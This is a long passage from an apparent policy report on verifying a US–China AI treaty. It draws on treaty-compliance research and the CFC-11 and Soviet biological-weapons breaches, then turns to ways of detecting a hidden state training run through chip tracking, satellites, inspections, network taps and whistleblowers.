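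Democracies more often abandon a treaty openly. In December 2001 the United States gave Russia six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. Notice is valuable to a treaty partner, which can use the time to restart its own AI training. But Chinese negotiators could fairly object that an American promise may not last beyond the next election.

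Independent courts can also stop a democracy from complying with a treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the international ruling nor the president's instruction was binding on Texas, and Texas executed one of the men that August. An AI treaty would need legislation from Congress, because courts will enforce a treaty only once lawmakers have written it into domestic law.

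### Research on regime type and compliance

Political scientists disagree about whether democracies keep their promises better. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) studied whether governments kept an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Governments with a strong rule of law kept it more often, but democracy by itself did not make compliance more likely.

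Any such comparison has a selection problem, because governments tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed the same monetary rule with a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons for joining, and found that the commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they matched members with similar non-members. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had already argued in 1996 that many treaties require little that their members would not have done anyway. A good record on such treaties is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under a demanding one, such as a cap on frontier training.

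The nuclear record has the same problem, so it supports Dodge and Hochberg less than it appears to. The International Atomic Energy Agency has reported six countries to the UN Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements, all for conduct under authoritarian governments. But the democracies that most wanted the bomb could have it without cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the United States, Britain and France to keep their weapons, and India and Israel never joined it. An AI cap would bind the leading developers, so democracies that wanted to exceed it could not do so legally.

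Studies of military alliances disagree about whether democracies keep their commitments better. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that non-democracies were more likely to break their commitments in wars between 1816 and 1944. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid, partly because their governments and policies change. Reliability also varied by period, as Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) calculated that states honoured 66% of their alliance commitments in wartime before 1945 but only 22% between then and 2003.

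Other researchers have studied whether leaders are punished at home for going back on their word. Michael Tomz (2007) asked Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had threatened to intervene and then did nothing than when he had stayed out from the start. Some autocrats may be punished too. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, found that other countries took threats from one-party states about as seriously as threats from democracies, and took threats from personal dictatorships less seriously. Her explanation is that senior officials in a one-party state can remove a leader who embarrasses them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) objected that many of the disputes in this kind of data contained no real threat.

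On Weeks's account, much depends on whether anyone in the Party could still punish Xi, who abolished the presidency's term limits in 2018. In survey experiments by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019), ordinary Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, though they rather liked vague bluster. None of this would restrain a covert AI project much, because the public cannot punish a breach it has not heard about, and many people in either country might applaud one that put their country ahead.

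The evidence on false reporting bears more directly on a treaty. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their lights at night. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 2% might be reported as 2.7%. The overstatement was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate and fewer institutions to stop them. If a treaty relied on each government's own count of its chips and training runs, both sides would have a reason to lie, but only the democracies would have an independent press and courts to contradict a false count.

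The case for an asymmetry rests mostly on *d*, the chance of discovery in time in the earlier calculation, and much less on *p*, the chance that a government runs a covert project. To use invented numbers, suppose both governments have a *p* of 0.4, but an American project has a 50% chance of being discovered in time and a Chinese one only 20%. The United States then faces a 32% risk of a Chinese project that isn't discovered in time, while China faces a 20% risk of an American one. Two equally dishonest governments could therefore face unequal risks. Beijing might learn of an American breach from a newspaper or a court filing, whereas Washington would have to find a Chinese one for itself, so the United States has more to gain from strong verification. Beijing could reasonably insist that inspectors also visit the Pentagon's laboratories, since Western governments have exempted their armed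 forces from almost every AI rule they have written.

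## How past treaty breaches in closed states came to light

Foreign governments would have to discover a Chinese breach for themselves, but outsiders have uncovered treaty breaches in closed states before. In the 2010s Chinese companies made a gas that an environmental treaty had banned, apparently without any order from Beijing, and scientists published evidence of it after about five years. From the 1970s the Soviet government secretly developed biological weapons after promising to give them up, and Western governments took more than 14 years to be sure of it.

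### CFC-11 and the foam makers

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) to make insulating foam for buildings and refrigerators. The gas destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required all its members to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

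*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) compared this expectation with air samples from remote sites around the world. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and about half as fast after that.

A rough calculation gives the emissions during that slowdown. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 1/57 of atmospheric CFC-11 each year. Around 2016 the atmosphere held some 5.2 million tonnes, so about 91,000 tonnes should have disappeared each year. The measured total fell by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so sources on the ground were releasing about 68,000. Montzka and colleagues' model gave 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, 13,000 ± 5,000 more than the 2002–2012 average.

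Changes in air circulation could have produced part of the odd pattern in the CFC-11 measurements. When the American team presented the figures at conferences in 2016, it could not yet say whether circulation explained them. Two further observations pointed to new emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, so the extra gas was probably entering the air in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it, though they acknowledged that circulation might have inflated their estimate of the increase by as much as half.

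The atmospheric scientists' paper appeared in May 2018, but people on the ground found culprits before they did. In June, the United Nations Environment Programme, which runs the treaty's secretariat, noted in its *UN Environment statement on sources of CFC emissions* (2018) that investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, pointed to China. The EIA published its findings in July. According to its *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*, 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used the gas, and executives called this common practice in the industry.

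Interviews could not establish how much gas was involved. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimated this using measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Each station records a steady background level of CFC-11, with spikes when polluted air arrives. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, as they explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They then looked for the map of emissions that best reproduced the spikes. Four separate modelling systems all showed higher emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an increase of 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

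That was at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because there are few monitoring stations and the two in Korea and Japan are not sensitive to emissions from western China.

### Beijing denies it and cracks down

The Chinese government disputed the finding while acting on the problem. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted a centre of the environment ministry as saying that sales of legal foaming agents matched the output of foam, which left no room for heavy use of CFC-11. This was weak evidence, because the figures came from the association of an industry that campaigners had just caught cheating. The centre also pointed out, fairly, that the atmospheric estimates were very uncertain.

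Chinese inspectors had seized only 84 tonnes of CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, about as much as the extra emissions from eastern China in four or five days. The Chinese government's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019) describes illegal plants they found later, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and two in idle buildings at other factories in Henan. In a late 2018 campaign, inspectors visited 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, roughly $200,000.

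The government also began to control the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese companies produced as a by-product. The ministry ordered them to install meters, and from June 2019 it kept teams of inspectors at all 16, in two-week shifts. This was probably a better use of inspectors than searching thousands of foam workshops. The government also announced plans for its own network of air monitoring stations.

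Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to about their level before the rise. In eastern China they fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 ± 3,000 below the average for 2014–2017. Exposure may not explain the whole drop, because emissions of two related chemicals had started falling one to two years earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already shrinking before the 2018 paper. The central environmental inspections of 2016 and 2017 may have helped, though nobody has shown that they did.

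Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* that other researchers have overestimated the illegal production. They modelled how long foam products last and what happens to them afterwards, and calculated that old products alone could have released 43,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in 2014–2018, with an upper limit of 56,000. The atmospheric estimate for those years is 69,000 ± 10,000, so the two ranges nearly meet. Old products may well account for part of the rise, but they don't explain why emissions then fell by a quarter in one year. Chinese inspectors did find illegal factories, and the sudden fall is much easier to explain if others closed too.

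The improvement seems to have lasted for at least one related gas. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from three stations inside China and found that the country's CFC-12 emissions fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024.

### Biological weapons under a civilian name

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but gives nobody the right to inspect. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

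The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses Biopreparat as its main example of a breach. The Soviet government created Biopreparat in 1973, nominally as a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines. According to the paper, it employed more than 50,000 people, who produced large stocks of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The army also ran its own laboratories.

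One of the army's laboratories, Compound 19, was in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. In April 1979 people in the south of the city began to die of anthrax. Guillemin's *Anthrax* (1999) puts the number of deaths at 64, and other counts go up to 68. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told the American documentary series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city.

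Russian émigré publications in the West soon reported an accident at a military plant. When the US embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet foreign ministry replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. In an article entitled "A Germ of Lying", the official news agency TASS accused Washington of trying to spur on the arms race. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American intelligence analysts quickly rejected the meat story. But the Soviet government refused to discuss the details, saying that public health was an internal matter, and the convention gave other members no way to compel it.

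The cover story worked better on some scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible for years. He could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the bacteria. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues interviewed families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and animals had died along the same line farther south. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. Fifteen years after the leak, The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quoted Meselson calling this "definitive proof".

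Western governments had by then learned of the wider programme from people who worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev but kept it from the public, apparently to avoid weakening him. Papers published by the National Security Archive describe a struggle over the programme inside the Kremlin in 1989 and 1990. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything but could not explain some of the equipment.

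Soviet experts, including Alibekov, visited American sites in return that December. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he saw how little remained of their old programme. He defected to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, was the Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the leak happened. In 1992 he banned the programme and said in an interview that the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible for the deaths. Senior Russian officers continued to question this. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before any foreigners had seen the Russian army's own laboratories. The US State Department now says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

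### Whether the culprit or the evidence matters more

| | CFC-11 | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke the rule | Companies, against national law | The state, on its leaders' orders |
| Physical trace | A gas that foreign stations could measure | Little beyond the 1979 outbreak |
| Time before discovery | About five years | Four years to suspicion, more than 14 to confirmation (from 1975) |
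| Effect of exposure | Emissions fell back within about a year of publication | Much of the programme ended; doubts about military sites remain |

These two cases alone aren't enough to show that outsiders detect breaches by companies more easily than breaches by states. The companies' breach left a trace in the air and the Soviet breach mostly did not, which could also explain the different outcomes.

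Iran's nuclear programme shows that physical traces can expose a government's breach as well as a company's, at least once an informant has told inspectors where to look. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA had been inspecting the sites Iran declared, but not the ones it hid. Once inspectors knew where to go, they took samples and found particles of enriched uranium.

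Who broke the rule seems to affect what happens after a breach is exposed. China's environment ministry could close the illegal CFC-11 plants without giving up anything it wanted, and it learned from foreign measurements what its own inspectors had missed. Iran's leaders wanted their nuclear programme and bargained over it under sanctions until 2015, when they accepted limits. They began to exceed those limits after the United States left the agreement in 2018. Gorbachev had reasons to want better relations with the West, but Soviet officials kept denying the biological weapons programme even after Pasechnik had described it to the British.

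China's record with inspectors is mostly clean, but much of it comes from inspections that could not have revealed a secret programme. The IAEA has never reported China to the Security Council for a breach, but it can vouch only for material at the sites it selects from those Beijing offers. In 2002 China became the first recognised nuclear-weapon state to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. China has published no figures for its civilian plutonium since the one for 2016, though this broke no rule because the reporting was voluntary. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have visited Chinese chemical plants many times. The US State Department's remaining doubts concern Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. Beijing rejects those doubts, and the dispute remains unsettled. The chemical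 weapons treaty lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection that the accused country cannot refuse, but no government has ever demanded one, of China or anyone else. American officials may think their evidence is too thin, or may fear that China would demand an inspection in return.

### What carries over to AI

Unlike CFC-11 production, a training run releases no gas that a station in South Korea could measure. It needs a data centre full of chips that draws a lot of power, but the same data centre could be answering customers' questions, which a treaty would allow. After 2010, making new CFC-11 for foam was illegal almost by definition, so a rise in emissions that old products couldn't explain meant that somebody was cheating. No level of electricity use would prove cheating on an AI treaty. In this respect an illegal training run is more like Biopreparat, whose equipment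 could also make vaccines.

Biopreparat also shows that a large covert project may not leak quickly. It was probably far larger than an AI project that absorbed DeepSeek and Alibaba would be, and it operated for 16 years before a senior insider reached the West. Soviet scientists could rarely travel and had few foreign friends. China's AI researchers are better connected, so they may be more likely to talk, unless travel limits like those on DeepSeek's staff become common.

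The most useful precedent may be China's monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Chinese inspectors struggled to find hidden CFC-11 plants, but they could place a team at each of the 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride. Advanced AI chips also come from a small number of factories, so a treaty could start by counting chips there. Counting would work less well for chips that China had bought before the count began or later made in an undeclared plant.

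Neither case gives much reason to expect quick detection. Scientists needed years of CFC-11 readings to rule out innocent explanations, whereas a company or government might need only months to train an illegal model.

Closing an illegal site would not undo the breach. The foam that Chinese factories made illegally will leak CFC-11 for decades, and eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than before the breach. If inspectors closed an illegal AI training site after the run had finished, the developer would still have the model. It could keep a copy on a few disks, which, unlike the foam, would emit nothing that foreigners could measure.

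## How a hidden state AI project could be detected

An illegal training run needs chips, electricity, a building and people who know how to train large models. Outsiders can look for each of these. How much they would find depends on the size of the project and where Beijing put it. Beijing could install the chips at a site it never declared to its treaty partners, or use a declared data centre and lie about what the chips there were doing. Satellites and informants can help find a secret site. Exposing a lie about a declared site takes inspectors, monitoring equipment or a staff member who talks.

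### A hidden laboratory with 10,000 chips

Suppose a state laboratory hides 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of their peak. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the laboratory could perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

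An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. The laboratory would therefore draw about 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties or ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table compares the hidden run with these caps and with some well-known models. Most of the models' compute figures are outside estimates.

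| | Training compute (FLOP) | Size of the hidden run by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposed cap | 10^24 | 31 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | about 10 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 1.5 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 6% |
| Loosest proposed cap | 10^27 | 3% |

The laboratory would break the strictest cap in three days, but would need almost eight years to reach the loosest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would do the same work), so the hidden laboratory would have 0.6% as much. It could not keep up while OpenAI was free to train, and even during a pause it would need years or much better algorithms to catch up.

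### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other if one of them had ample resources and meant to cheat. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because chips come from very few factories and secret buildings may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a large run no longer needs a large building.

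The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory where tracking failed.

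Existing chips are harder to track. A treaty would probably begin with each government declaring how many it had, and the other side would need its own estimate to check that number against. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight, and the same must be true of self-reporting by governments.

The best public estimates of China's chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents in breach of US export controls, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about two million, but the 90% confidence interval for the smuggled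 chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached the smuggling figure in two ways. It first counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of these, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. To allow for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that the known cases were about a quarter of the whole, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a loose guide to chip smuggling. This method gave a middle estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sold, and gave 700,000.

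Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This kind of comparison is hard to defeat because the two governments collect their figures separately, but it can't show where in China the servers went.

The smuggled chips are not necessarily part of a secret project, since selling them is legal inside China and most of them presumably run ordinary commercial models. But American sales records don't show who has them, and 660,000 would be enough for 66 laboratories like the one in the example. If China had two million chips and declared 1.9 million, these estimates would be far too rough to reveal the difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a better estimate.

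Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are known only to be in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold about 15% of the world total, although it looked only for large ones.

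### How much China could hide before a treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group estimated that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert chips amounting to between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This estimate comes from a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

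For the roughly 20 million chips in Epoch AI's data, the range is 20,000 to 280,000. Even the low end is twice the size of the laboratory in the example. The deal in Plan A happens later, when the world has many more chips, and the median in the discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance of detection.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) makes this sound more reassuring than it is, because it treats the AI Futures Project's estimate, which is a share of the world's compute, as a share of China's. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and part of the scenario, says the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. But if China has a tenth of the world's compute and hides 1.4% of the world total, it has hidden 14% of its own, leaving only 86% of its chips under audit.

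According to Alexander, the group calculated that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That calculation depends on the treaty slowing the spread of new algorithms, because a small project with the latest methods could move much faster. A covert project could also give China a military advantage without an intelligence explosion.

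### Buildings and electricity

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the easiest part to recognise from above. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this changes with size, using slightly lower power figures than the example above.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite would show | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
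| 10,000 | 10 MW | A big cooling plant on an oddly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. The evidence comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This is a single study with few small sites, and nobody had tried to hide the buildings. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than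 researchers with public images.

The hidden laboratory, at 14 megawatts, would be barely above this limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that construction visible from space did not always match what companies had announced. Satellites are therefore a good way to check whether a declared site exists and how fast it is growing, but they can't show what its chips are computing.

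Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Bitcoin mines, cold stores and some factories also draw steady power, so a steady load would only justify a closer look. In China, the state owns the grid companies, so foreigners could get the records only if Beijing handed them over or somebody stole them.

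*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, lists the difficulty of proving that secret sites don't exist among the main challenges of verification. A single photograph can prove that a country has an illegal data centre, but no number of them can rule one out, so an honest government may have trouble convincing a rival that it has nothing to hide.

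### Inspectors and monitoring equipment

The simplest way to check a declared data centre is to send in inspectors, who could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, and that physical access can often stand in for technology that is not ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a stronger claim, comparing an unapproved training run under inspection to a plane trying to leave a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison holds only for sites that inspectors know about. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections of undeclared sites.

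*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how to monitor the chips themselves. It seeks methods that would work against a state determined to hide a breach, and it covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, a category that includes the hidden laboratory. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough by itself.

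| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip has run | Basic versions are common; secure ones need years of work | Work on chips whose maker or owner has tampered with them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Early development; possible to add to existing chips | Activity on connections without a tap |
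| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Technical problems unsolved | False declarations designed to pass the tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know | Ready | Projects with few or very loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Ready | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and informants | In use | Unclear; findings are hard to share |

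The equipment in the first three rows can monitor only chips that inspectors know about or that left the factory with monitoring built in, so it would be of little use against a secret stock of older chips. It would be most useful in a nominal halt, where a company secretly continues work at a declared site.

Much of this equipment would support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for an illegal training run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s that its operator says are answering customers' questions, and inspectors can confirm 90% of the work. The unconfirmed 10% is equivalent to 10,000 chips, as many as the hidden laboratory has. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, inspectors would have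 to confirm about 99.7% of the work.

Network taps could supply some of the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching them to every cable that carries data between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original. An auditor could later pick some of the fingerprints and ask the operator for the data behind them. If the operator had altered that data, it would not match the fingerprints. The auditor would see only the samples, so most of the operator's secrets would stay private.

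The cables leading out of a data centre are easier to monitor than the connections between the chips inside. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that taps on the outgoing cables would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Far more data passes between the chips, including most of the traffic of a training run, and Cankaya thinks that taps there would have to be introduced in stages.

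A cheaper method would limit what the chips can do. Training a model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering a question in text produces very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of chips, such as 128 per group, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could use cameras and visits to check that nobody had rewired the building, without seeing any company's code.

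None of the advanced methods is ready for use against a government. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research, although they think engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to each chip, in under two years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a complete system of taps, repeated computations, memory wiping and physical guards. Engineers do not yet know what a treaty would require, and Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, asks governments and AI companies in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* to say which claims they most want checked.

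Chinese researchers have joined this work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Broadly, these rely on people who carry out checks, proofs that a developer can supply, and evidence from chips and data centres. The researchers stress that the methods differ in maturity and that public authorities will need to be involved in finding arrangements both countries accept. The paper is a sign that specialists in China will discuss verification with foreigners, but it is not evidence that the People's Liberation Army would let inspectors in.

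Both armies would have reasons to refuse inspections, since inspectors would learn a good deal just from walking around a military laboratory. The Oxford report describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because information that reassures a rival may also be useful to it. Much of the research is therefore on ways to confirm a claim about a model without revealing the model.

### People who know

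A training run needs engineers, electricians, managers and people to buy the chips, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few layers of verification that governments could set up quickly. They envisage narrow, confidential programmes in which employees report suspected breaches to the treaty's verifiers rather than to the press. They also looked for ways to protect employees from state suppression, which is difficult in China, where officials could treat such a report as espionage. A treaty could oblige each government to exempt these reports from its secrecy laws. For that to work, an employee in Hangzhou would have to believe that Beijing, having been caught breaking the rest of the treaty, would still honour the exemption.

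Routine interviews offer some protection, because if inspectors talk to everyone, nobody stands out for having talked. Inspectors could also interview people abroad. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their families out of the country for this purpose, but the inspectors never used it before the war began. A scientist who agreed to go would still have left behind parents, friends and colleagues.

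Suppose a hidden laboratory employs 500 people who understand what they are doing, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within three years is 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests a much lower rate. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and ran for 16 years before a senior insider defected, or roughly one defection per 800,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance that someone at the laboratory talks within three years is about 0.2%.

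Neither figure is a forecast. Many of Biopreparat's workers probably didn't know what the work was for, and China's AI researchers have more foreign contacts than Soviet scientists had. But the gap between 78% and 0.2% shows how heavily the estimate depends on the behaviour of a few hundred people whom nobody can survey.

Intelligence services don't need Beijing's permission, and they can look for chip purchases, researchers' movements and site construction as well as the training run itself. This gives them more time to detect the project, because assembling the laboratory would take far longer than the 90-day run in the example. Intelligence services have a mixed record in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, and in 2023 the agency's director said it had made progress in rebuilding its network.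 Even good intelligence can be awkward to use, because showing it to other governments may expose the source.

### Why counting chips works less well over time

Chip tracking depends on a few companies, mostly based in the United States and allied countries. If China could make enough advanced chips itself, foreign sales records would no longer be a good guide to how many it has. It is still some way from that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. But even a small share of Nvidia's output is large compared with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, or they would have to accept Beijing's production figures.

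A chip factory would be harder to hide than a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. They expect searches for data centres to fail long before searches for factories do.

More efficient training is probably the bigger threat to detection. Less than two years after the original GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most tests with about a sixth of the compute. If the number of chips needed to train a given model in 90 days fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 3,300 in a year, 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. It would drop below the limit of satellite detection within the first year, and by the third it would look from outside like any mid-sized office. A treaty could slow this by restricting research on algorithms, since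 new methods would otherwise reach the hidden laboratory too.

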